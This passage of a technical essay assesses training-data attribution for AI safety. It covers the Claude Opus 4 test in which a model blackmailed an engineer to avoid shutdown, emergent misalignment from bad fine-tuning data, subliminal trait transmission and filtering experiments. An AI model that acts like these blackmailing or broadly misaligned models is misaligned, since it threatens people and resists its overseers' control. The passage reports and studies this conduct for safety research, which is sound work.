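F approximates the Hessian using the training gradients. When λ is much larger than F, the Hessian hardly affects the scores and ξ is close to 1. As λ shrinks, directions in which the loss surface is nearly flat gain weight and ξ generally falls. The researchers choose the λ at which the average ξ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5.

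The theory gives a condition under which more damping improves a version of LDS, but checking it exactly would require retraining. The value 0.5 is a practical substitute for that check, and 0.4 or 0.6 worked about as well. In six settings with small models of digits, photographs and piano music, the chosen damping λ gave a much better LDS than no damping and often came close to the best. None of the six involved a language model. The procedure can keep a developer from rejecting a good method because of poorly chosen damping, but ξ does not indicate whether the resulting scores are good.

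### Chains of proxies

Even if attribution scores correlate fairly strongly with tail-patch effects, and tail-patch effects correlate fairly strongly with retraining effects, the scores may not predict retraining effects.

Let X be the attribution score for a group of documents, Y its tail-patch effect and Z its retraining effect. Scale all three to have a variance of 1, and write r for the correlations. The part of X that Y does not predict has a standard deviation of √(1 − r_XY²), and the corresponding part of Z has √(1 − r_YZ²). These leftover parts can be related in any way, from perfectly opposed to perfectly aligned, so

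r_XZ lies between r_XY r_YZ − √[(1 − r_XY²)(1 − r_YZ²)] and r_XY r_YZ + √[(1 − r_XY²)(1 − r_YZ²)]

If X and Y correlate at 0.8, and Y and Z at 0.6, the correlation between X and Z can be anywhere in the range 0.48 ± 0.48, or 0 to 0.96. It is 0, for example, when X and Z are unrelated and Y = 0.8X + 0.6Z. Similarly, attribution scores and tail-patch might agree because both use gradients from the finished model, while tail-patch and retraining agree for some other reason.

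In a chain of two correlations, the ends are guaranteed to correlate positively only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1. Longer chains need even stronger correlations.

| Correlation at every link | Lowest possible with two links | Lowest possible with three links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 | −0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

These are worst cases. Multiplying the correlations, which gives 0.48 in the example, is correct if X adds no information about Z once we know Y. This is Prentice's condition again, and it requires separate evidence.

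The bound also assumes that every correlation is measured over the same groups of documents in the same model. The published links don't meet this requirement, because LoRIF's linear relationship is across methods, LDS is calculated across random subsets, and the small-to-large comparisons are made across datasets. They therefore can't be combined to give even a lower limit for the whole chain.

Where retraining is feasible, it is better to measure tail-patch and retraining effects on the same interventions. The 24-setting design described earlier has 144 removals. Measuring a tail-patch effect for each would add only a few training steps per removal, and regressing the retraining effects on these measurements would give tail-patch its own slope and surrogate threshold effect. A developer could then measure tail-patch on the frontier model itself, but would still have to assume that the slope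 holds at that scale.

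## Tests on misaligned behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with dangerous medical advice, mistakes in school mathematics and other narrow datasets.

Paulo and colleagues asked their models 44 questions, on topics ranging from first aid to what the model would do as ruler of the world. Before fine-tuning, a judge rated more than 95% of the answers from OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, as acceptable. After one pass through the examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and training on bad advice strengthens a malicious one, which affects its answers to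 other questions too. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues did not see the effect when they stated in the prompts that the insecure code was for teaching.

Retraining is cheap because the bad data enter only in fine-tuning. At the earlier price, the 12 runs for each of Paulo and colleagues' filters would cost less than $2, plus grading. Researchers can therefore measure how often a retrained model gives harmful free-form answers, which the retraining checks on grammar, facts and arithmetic did not measure.

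### Filtering compared with random removal

All the examples in Paulo and colleagues' main experiment were bad advice, so a filter could work only by separating the worst examples from the less bad ones. The researchers removed a fifth of the examples in three ways.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the highest scores | About 40% |
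| 20% with the lowest scores | Almost 55% |

The scores identified which examples did more harm, but their sum would not have predicted these misalignment rates. Fine-tuning raised the rate by roughly 40 percentage points. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed it, although it should have fallen by about 8 points if each example contributed its own share. The examples are largely redundant, like the articles on Marie Curie's birthplace. Training on a random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

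The scores also distinguished between examples in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by score and trained separate models on each. The misalignment rate generally fell from the highest-scoring tenth to the lowest. It was about 20 points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

High-scoring examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong. One advised someone returning from a career break to claim to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, while a low-scoring example recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. These properties explain only part of the difference. Selecting examples by a language model's ratings of such properties changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

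They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that rates harm from the text alone. When all the advice was bad, removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect. In a second dataset, where half of the advice was good, WildGuard scored 0.9998 at identifying the bad advice and EK-FAC scored 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even so, removing the top 20% by EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than removing the top 20% by WildGuard. As in Rosser and Lee's experiment, finding more of the bad examples did not guarantee a better result.

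Goodfire studied a harmful behaviour that arose unintentionally during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. Before this stage, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of samples when the request included a 50-word limit.

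The researchers ranked the 378,000 training pairs, changed the data, and repeated the preference training from the checkpoint that preceded it. They then tested each model on 120 harmful requests with similar formatting instructions.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
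| Removing every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

The first result is the clearest evidence for the ranking, because the researchers also removed random sets of pairs for comparison. Swapping labels removes 30,000 pairs that mostly reward compliance, but it also adds 30,000 that mostly reward refusal. Part of the larger reduction may therefore come from the added pairs, so the reduction doesn't measure how much harm the original pairs did.

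The last intervention probably removed much more data. Twenty language models had written the answers, so if they contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of the four chosen models. A removal this large needs its own random control of the same size. The four methods for choosing source models also selected four different sets, which makes it harder to say that particular sources were responsible.

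### Probes and influence on a concept

Goodfire ranked the training pairs with a probe. For 150 harmful requests, the researchers took the difference in internal activations between the answer given after preference training and the refusal given before it, then averaged these differences to get the probe's direction. For each training pair, they measured how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers matched this direction.

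In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues show how such a probe relates to an influence function. A standard query measures influence on the wording of particular answers, so it can favour training examples that merely share their vocabulary. Kowal and colleagues instead measure influence on a concept such as "evil". If v is the direction for the concept and a(x) is the model's activation on a test example x, the score for training example z is, apart from the sign convention,

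∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the usual formula with the concept's activation as the behaviour f. Ignoring the Hessian and the way parameters connect the activations on different inputs leaves a much simpler quantity, roughly proportional to

v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer)]

The difference method measures how much more strongly the training answer expresses the concept than the answer the model would have written anyway. The vector filter, the simplest version, leaves out this comparison and scores only the training answer. On 1,000 examples, the influence function took 1,161 seconds, the difference method 142 seconds and the vector filter 57 seconds. The influence function's time does not include preparing the inverse Hessian.

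To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. A judge scored each retrained model from 0 to 100 for evil and, separately, for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples that ranked highest for evil substantially reduced the evil score, and their method, Concept Influence, did better than the standard influence function on all four datasets.

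The difference probe and the vector filter came close to gradients when the training examples resembled the behaviour, as bad medical advice does. They did much worse on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Wrong sums don't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave badly. These methods are therefore a reasonable substitute for gradients only when the examples that cause a behaviour resemble it, and a developer investigating an unexplained behaviour may not know whether they do.

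Goodfire's comparison does not settle whether probes are generally better than influence functions. The probe did best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but a language-model judge and LESS, a gradient method, were ahead at the smallest removal. For LESS, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters on 5% of the data, and they did not test EK-FAC.

### Controls in the three studies

A convincing filtering result needs a comparison with removing the same amount of data at random, repeated runs with different seeds, a test on a second model, and a check that filtering did not damage the model's other abilities.

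| Study | Random removal | Several seeds | Second model retrained | Capability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | None described | Number not stated | Yes | On ordinary fine-tuning data only |
| Paulo and colleagues | Yes | 12 runs per filter | Yes, ten more | None |
| Goodfire | Yes | Number not stated | No | Yes |

None of the three studies has all four. Kowal and colleagues compare removing the highest-scoring examples with removing the lowest-scoring ones. This controls for the amount of data, but it can't separate the effect of finding the bad examples from the effect of discarding the harmless ones.

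The missing control matters most in the test on OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations written by people. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest also gave an instruction score of 67, with an evil score of only 0.8. But a model trained on a random 5% might also follow instructions well and stay close to its original evil score, because it would have had much less training.

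Paulo and colleagues' results show why a capability check is useful even when all the data are bad. Models trained on the least influential 20% of the data gave bad advice in the original subject less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Some of the fall in broad misalignment may therefore reflect weaker learning of the training task. In ordinary fine-tuning, a filter that weakens learning in this way would also remove skills the developer wanted.

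In Goodfire's tests, removing 30,000 pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following but slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Swapping labels also slightly lowered the mathematics score. A reduction of 63% is probably too large to be seed noise, though smaller differences between ranking methods could be. The harmful behaviour was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, but Goodfire did not retrain that model, so it couldn't show that the same pairs caused the behaviour there.

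Filtering may also fail because no group of fine-tuning examples causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee suspected this for most of the habits they failed to remove. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers a similar explanation for traits of Google's Gemini models, in which pretraining fixes a trait and fine-tuning on any data then produces an assistant with it. If so, fine-tuning on answers from an unrelated model should produce the trait too. The paper also considers the hypothesis that the selection of prompts changes the model's behaviour even when every answer is good. A filter that examines only answers would then miss the cause.

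### When no document looks suspicious

A model can also acquire a trait from data in which nothing looks wrong. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a model on number sequences generated by another model, and it acquired some of that model's traits, such as a fondness for owls or broad misalignment. They named this subliminal learning. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, it occurs only when the two models share the same base model.

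Attribution scores depend on how each example changes the model, so they might identify the responsible examples, which neither a human reader nor a harmfulness classifier can find by their meaning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trying to trace preferences for three animals in each. They ranked the training sequences by attribution score, trained models on the top and bottom tenths with ten seeds each, and compared how often the models named the target animal.

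EK-FAC scores for whole sequences separated the data well for Qwen2.5-3B, poorly for Llama 3.2-1B and hardly at all for OLMo 3 7B, except for one animal. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the top and bottom tenths did not differ significantly. Scoring individual tokens worked better, with a difference between the tenths of 0.25 to 1.3 times the full effect of fine-tuning. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one combination and failed in another.

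Whole-document filters are at a disadvantage here because the signal seems to lie in a small share of tokens scattered across many documents. Suppose each document has 30 tokens and each token independently has a 10% chance of carrying the signal. Documents then contain three such tokens on average, and the top tenth contain about six each. Even with a perfect ranking, discarding the top tenth of documents would remove only about 20% of the signal, whereas a perfect token filter could remove all of it by discarding a tenth of the tokens.

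A correct ranking would also be hard to recognise. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even after someone has traced a behaviour to the right data, the relation between the two remains unclear. Relevance ratings are useless here, and only retraining can show whether the scores are right.

### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

In a fictional test scenario, some AI models threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials. In May 2026, Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ..." (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

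The claim that Claude learned misaligned behaviour from science fiction is an attribution claim about pretraining data, and the direct test would be to retrain the model without such text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the source of the claim, reports no such test and no attribution scores for the text. Its main conclusion is only that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it faced the test scenario, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of using tools. The researchers say that the model "most likely" learned how AIs behave from science fiction.

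Three kinds of evidence support their account.

- They ran further safety training on a smaller Claude model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so this training was not causing it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version, describes this as a scaled-down run that focused on alignment data. It therefore says little about whether reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as coding, contributed.
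- In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model was drawing on general expectations about AIs, but these could come from many kinds of text.
- Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail.

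The third result is the strongest evidence that text about AIs can change this behaviour, but it measures the effect of adding good stories, not of removing bad ones. The success of a remedy doesn't establish the cause. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% by training a model to give users thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas, but this doesn't show that the model misbehaved because of bad advice in its pretraining data.

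Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test on smaller models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text about AI. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by resampling other documents. They also added synthetic documents about badly behaved or well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the data. They tested the models on two sets of questions, each question offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered the scenarios in only the first set.

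| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This supports the general idea that text about AI influences how a model predicts an AI will act. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's specific claim, because the filter removed both general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Adding documents about misaligned AIs had no effect on the second set of questions. After safety training, the model given these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one.

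A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model was only slightly better than chance. That is very different from deliberately blackmailing someone. Tice and colleagues also used only one seed for each dataset, so their error bars show variation between versions of the prompt, not between training runs. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $50,000 at the earlier price, so eight seeds each for the filtered and unfiltered data would cost about $800,000.

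Anthropic's explanation is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Kutasov and colleagues have good evidence that their new training data reduce blackmail, which is what they needed to know to improve Claude, but much less evidence about which pretraining documents caused the blackmail.

### Using scores from another model

Paulo and colleagues repeated their filtering test on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the highest-scoring 20% of examples led to less misalignment than removing the lowest-scoring 20%. But the examples in each group differed from model to model. Scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on the automotive advice, and some pairs of models had negative correlations on the career and educational advice.

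Seed noise explains only a little of the disagreement between models. Scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75–0.85, and correcting for that much noise would raise the correlations between models from 0.3–0.6 to about 0.4–0.75. The remaining disagreement could come from attribution errors specific to each model, or from real differences in which examples affect each model.

Retraining suggests that at least some of the differences are real. For OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, filtering generally worked best when it used the model's own scores. If the same examples affected all three models equally, the most accurate scores should have been the best filter for all of them. Scores from other models still helped, but usually less. Scores from a model in the same family did not always transfer better, and within the Qwen families there was no simple trend with size.

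For a frontier developer, this is a bigger problem for small proxy models than for attribution itself. The developer can compute scores on its own model, so it doesn't need a ranking computed on another one. But a small model used to test the resulting filter may depend on different examples, so the test can make the filter look more or less effective than it is. Subliminal learning is the extreme case, because a proxy built on a different base model would not acquire the trait with or without the suspect data.

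Model-dependence is less of a problem for the claim that a method works. The same procedure ranked the extremes correctly in all 11 models, even though it selected different examples in each, which is a reason to expect it to work on another model of similar size fine-tuned on bad advice. This result doesn't justify the same expectation for other kinds of data, since Weckbecker and colleagues found that a method's success varied between models when the signal was subliminal.

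The positive filtering results show that attribution can find fine-tuning data that contribute to a safety problem. Paulo et al. and Goodfire both reduced harmful free-form answers by more than random removal did. Because they retrained the models, this is evidence that the removed data helped cause the harmful answers and not just resembled them. But the reductions were partial. About 40% of the answers from Paulo et al.'s model were still misaligned after the best 20% filter, and Goodfire's 30,000-pair filter left more than a third of the original harmful answers.

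None of the three studies predicted the size of a reduction before measuring it. Paulo and colleagues' 11 models and three datasets provide up to 33 settings for testing such predictions. A regression across these settings could estimate how much the misalignment rate changes with a given difference in scores. All 33 settings involve bad advice introduced in fine-tuning, so the result would apply only to that kind of data.

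## Matching the safety decision to the evidence

How much validation an attribution score needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. The table ranks four uses by how much harm an error would do, from least to most.

| Use | Cost of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents for people to read | Some hours of the readers' time | Readers find the top-ranked documents more useful than the results of a keyword search |
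| Filtering training data | Lost data, a wasted training run, or a filter that makes the behaviour worse | Retraining tests on similar data, with random removals for comparison, and tests of the filtered model |
| Naming the cause of an incident | A remedy aimed at the wrong data, while the real cause stays in place | Retraining without the suspected documents and, separately, without the other plausible sources |
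| Declaring a dataset safe | A harmful model that nobody is watching for | A measured detection rate on harmful datasets of the kind feared, at a relevant scale |

People who read the top-ranked documents can judge whether the scores were useful. A team can check this beforehand, with no retraining, by mixing those documents with keyword search results and asking readers to rate them without knowing which are which.

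A developer who filters data will test the new model anyway, and should base the decision to release it on that test. The scores mainly determine whether the training run was worth its cost, which is trivial for a small fine-tuning run but not for a frontier model. But if a behaviour is too rare to show up in testing, or appears only after later training, the developer is relying on the scores and needs much stronger evidence for them.

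Naming a cause is harder because several sources may each be sufficient. If either of two websites would have taught a model to blackmail people, investigators who retrain it without one site at a time will see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither site matters. They should also remove both together, and add each one separately to data that contains neither. Without these tests, they can fairly call a source a plausible contributor, but not the cause.

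### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Only a few documents get high scores, and a developer can read them, or remove them before retraining. Nearly all the rest of the data gets low scores, and there is no comparably easy way to check those.

Low scores can also mislead about the dataset as a whole, even when they are correct for every document. If a million documents each raise the rate of a behaviour by 0.00001 percentage points, no practical test could distinguish any one of those effects from zero. But if the effects add up, together they raise the rate by 10 points.

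As described earlier, the usual loss and heavy damping can also shrink the scores of documents that matter. Finally, scores cover only the behaviours that someone queried, so data with low scores for dangerous medical advice may still teach a model to write insecure code.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 10% of the datasets a company considers are harmful. Its audit clears 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity), and tests on small models show that it catches 80% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity). For a frontier model, the company doesn't know the sensitivity, which might be only 40%. The table shows the audit's results for 1,000 datasets at each sensitivity.

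| | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful datasets flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Harmful datasets cleared | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless datasets flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless datasets cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a flagged dataset is harmful | 64% | 47% |
| Chance that a cleared dataset is harmful | 2.3% | 6.6% |

A clean result cuts the risk that a dataset is harmful from 10% to 2.3% if the audit works as well as it did on small models, but only to 6.6% if its sensitivity has halved. The company might not notice the lost sensitivity, because the share of datasets flagged falls only from 12.5% to 8.5%. A flag is still useful in both cases, since about half or more of the flagged datasets are harmful and the company can investigate them.

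To bring the risk below 1%, the audit would have to catch at least 91.4% of harmful datasets. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the audit on 34 harmful datasets with no misses, and the result would apply only to the kinds of harm in those datasets. For example, catching planted documents is little evidence that the audit would catch harm spread thinly over thousands of ordinary ones.

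If a second audit also catches 40% of harmful datasets and its errors are independent of the first audit's, a dataset that passes both has a 4.2% chance of being harmful. But two gradient-based methods are likely to miss the same datasets, in which case the second clean result adds almost nothing.

### How many tests it takes to rule out reversals

Before acting on a proxy, a developer will want to know how often filtering based on it makes the behaviour worse. If such reversals happen 5% of the time, the chance of seeing none in n independent interventions is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 interventions without a reversal show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. If one reversal occurs, the developer needs 93 interventions to reach the same conclusion. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 interventions without a reversal.

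Only interventions that the proxy favoured count towards the 59. The 24-setting design described earlier includes 48 removals of the highest-scoring documents, so it would fall short even if its settings did not share training recipes.

The retraining effects must also be large compared with their standard errors. If every filter's true benefit is only two standard errors, each filter has a 2.3% chance of appearing to do harm, and the chance of at least one such false reversal among 59 filters is about 75%. If the true benefit is four standard errors, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

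The bound applies only to the class of interventions tested. Tests of filters for planted backdoors don't show how often filters for flattery will backfire, and tests on small models don't bound the rate for a frontier model. Even within the class, a 5% rate would mean that a developer who applies 20 filters should expect one to backfire.

### Grades of surrogate

Drug regulators also match the strength of evidence to the decision. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* divides surrogates into three grades.

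- **Candidate:** researchers are still evaluating whether it predicts a benefit to patients.
- **Reasonably likely:** there is a strong biological or epidemiological reason to expect that it does, but not enough clinical data to establish it.
- **Validated:** there is a clear mechanism, and clinical data provide strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit.

The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure for strokes, but only accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is just reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Between 2010 and 2012, it based 45% of its new drug approvals on a surrogate.

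Choosing between the grades takes judgment because no numerical threshold separates them. When the FDA introduced accelerated approval, it wrote that whether an endpoint is reasonably likely to predict a benefit "is inevitably a matter of judgment".

The table suggests counterparts for attribution scores. They are a proposal, not an existing standard.

| Grade | Proposed evidence | Uses it would support |
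|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The scores beat keyword search or random selection in at least one test. | Choosing documents to read and planning experiments |
| Reasonably likely | Across many settings, the scores predict the size of retraining effects, and the planned filter exceeds the surrogate threshold effect. | Filtering, if confirmatory retraining has already begun |
| Validated | In addition, predictions written down in advance were correct for larger models, over as many tenfold increases in compute as the decision requires. | Filtering without further confirmation, and evidence about the cause of an incident |

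Like the FDA's grades, these grades would apply only to a stated use, such as filtering bad advice out of fine-tuning data. None of them would be enough to declare a dataset safe, because they measure how well attribution scores predict the effects of chosen interventions, not how many harmful datasets an audit misses.

### Accelerated approval and its record

Accelerated approval lets patients with serious diseases get a drug years earlier, but the drug may turn out not to work, so the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out. On 30 September 2026, for example, the FDA withdrew the accelerated approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that a larger trial had failed to show longer survival.

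Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. Nearly a quarter of those with a final outcome had been withdrawn. Conversion doesn't always show that a drug lengthens survival, because some confirmatory trials measured another surrogate.

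Companies have often been slow to finish these trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Four were between five and almost twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

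Delay can be a bad sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with little apparent benefit, or with safety concerns, took longer to receive regular approval. Starting the confirmatory trial early may help. In Tibau and colleagues' data, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years when it was not, though there were only 31 withdrawals and their times varied widely.

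A law passed in the 2023 budget lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets three conditions: the trial has a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and patients have started to enrol. The trial should start before approval because once patients can get a drug from their doctor, few will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The law also requires progress reports about every 180 days and lets the FDA withdraw approval faster if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

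### Confirmatory retraining at a laboratory

A laboratory similarly loses the chance to confirm attribution scores after it acts on them. Once the filtered model is released, its researchers move on to the next one, the code and data change, and nobody has a reason to pay for the comparison. Confirmatory retraining should therefore start before the frontier run.

Suppose a laboratory removes 50,000 documents from its pretraining data because their attribution scores link them to flattery. It could train models, each with 10²³ operations, on the full data, on the data without those documents, and on the data without 50,000 random ones. With eight seeds per dataset, the 24 runs would cost about $4.2 million at the earlier price, or 2.4% of the cost of one frontier run. They would take about ten weeks on 1,000 H100s, whereas confirming a cancer drug's accelerated approval takes a median of about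 three years.

Before the runs begin, the laboratory should write down how much it expects flattery to fall, how it will measure this, when it will finish and what it will do if the prediction fails. It should choose the analysis in advance because people are good at finding a favourable one afterwards. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified concerns with three of 24 drugs. For two of them, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. The laboratory should also measure how often the models flatter users, since a confirmatory run that measures only loss would replace one proxy with another.

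If the prediction fails, the laboratory should stop citing the filter as a safety measure and reconsider using it for the next model. Someone outside the team that built the filter should make that decision, because AI laboratories have no equivalent of the FDA to withdraw approval. Even if the prediction succeeds, some doubt would remain, because a model trained with 10²³ operations uses only a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model.

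Even a few retrainings can correct the average error of many predictions. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) consider an AI model that predicts heart failure from electrical recordings of the heart. They estimate a treatment's effect by comparing the model's predictions before and after treatment. They point out that nobody can test whether the recordings capture how the treatment works without true outcomes, but that a small number of true outcomes can correct the bias.

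A laboratory with 200 proposed filters could choose 20 at random and, for each one, retrain the model without the documents it removes. If the attribution scores predict an average improvement of 3 points across all 200 filters, but the measured improvements for the 20 average 1.2 points less than predicted, the corrected estimate for all 200 is an average of 1.8 points. This correction does not show which of the 180 untested filters are bad.

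### Audits after adoption

Once a developer starts acting on a proxy without checking it, the proxy's mistakes stop appearing in the data. Under the ship-or-test rule described earlier, a company runs an A/B test only when the evaluation is inconclusive. Schultzberg proves that the results of those tests are compatible with any failure rate among the changes the company ships untested.

In his simulation, a company considers 150 changes per round and ships about 19 of them based on the evaluation alone. From the seventh round, large gains in the evaluation score no longer come with gains for users, as could happen if developers learned to raise the grader's scores without helping users. The share of shipped changes that fail to help then rises to 31%, although the rule was meant to keep it to at most 10%. A statistical monitor on the changes that still go to an A/B test detects the problem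 in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

The remedy is to test a random sample of the changes that the rule would approve. When the company audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically 3.5 rounds after it began. If the company then went back to testing every change, an average of 23 harmful changes got through after the problem began, compared with 59 without audits. If it only added the audit results to its data and refitted the rule, 31 got through.

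Detection took roughly 27 audited changes. A laboratory that approves five filters a year would need more than five years to collect that many, even if it audited every one. With so few decisions, auditing only a sample makes little sense, so the laboratory should run confirmatory retraining for each filter at the largest scale it can afford.

Cleared datasets need audits too. If a company retrains only to investigate flagged datasets, it will learn how many were false alarms but not how many harmful datasets it missed. It could also pick 20 cleared datasets at random and train small models with and without each. In the earlier example, this audit would find at least one harmful dataset 37% of the time if the risk were 2.3%, and 74% of the time if it were 6.6%, assuming the small models reveal the harm. Finding none would therefore be only mildly reassuring.

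### How selection weakens a validated relationship

Researchers usually try several attribution methods and report the best. Suppose ten methods all have a true LDS of 0.40 and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.08. The highest of the ten measurements will average about 0.52. The exaggeration is smaller when all the methods are tested on the same retrained models, because their errors then tend to be correlated. The solution is to test the top-scoring method again on new training runs.

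Choosing among filters causes a similar problem. If a proxy correlates at 0.8 with the retraining effect across all candidate filters, and both are normally distributed, the correlation among the 5% of filters with the best proxy results is only 0.44. The proxy can therefore be useful for ruling out bad filters but a poor guide to which of the top 5% is best.

A more serious failure occurs when the method greatly overestimates a few filters. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate filters. For 990 of them, the predicted improvements are exactly right and spread evenly between 0 and 5 points. The other ten have a predicted improvement of 8 points but no effect. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement is 0.86, yet a developer who picks the filter with the best prediction will always get a useless one. A validation study of 30 randomly chosen filters would miss all ten about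 three quarters of the time. Researchers should therefore run the same search that the developer will run, and retrain using the highest-ranked filters.

Rewriting documents until their scores fall goes even further beyond the evidence. Scores validated for predicting the effect of removing documents may not predict the effect of rewriting them. Rewriting might change the wording that affects the gradients but leave the harmful lesson intact. The developer would then have a dataset with low scores that still teaches the model the behaviour.

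A rule with a fixed threshold can lead to a milder version of this. In Schultzberg's main example, a change that only just passes has a 10% chance of not helping users, but the average for shipped changes is 4.9% because many pass by a comfortable margin. He warns that teams reduce this margin if they stop improving a change as soon as it passes. If every change only just passed, the average would roughly double, to 10%.

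### Acting before validation

A developer should sometimes filter on unvalidated scores. Removing 0.1% of the training data has almost no downside, while validating the scores could take months, during which people use the unfiltered model. Patients made the same argument about drugs, and the FDA created accelerated approval partly in response.

Suppose a filter has a 30% chance of lowering the rate of bad answers by 2 points, a 5% chance of raising it by 2 points, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it lowers the rate by 0.5 points. If that reduction is worth more than the data the filter removes, the developer should apply the filter now.

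The best reply is that the developer may feel safer because of the filter and drop another safeguard. If that safeguard would have lowered the rate by 1 point, the average result is 0.5 points worse than if the developer had never filtered. A promise to check later is also easy to break. In 2021, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a long-term safety study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients by autumn 2025, while the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

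Another method that needs few resources may also work better than the filter. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with planted bad advice, a language model that read the examples did better than every attribution method. Even a filter that needs few resources can do harm by removing useful warnings.

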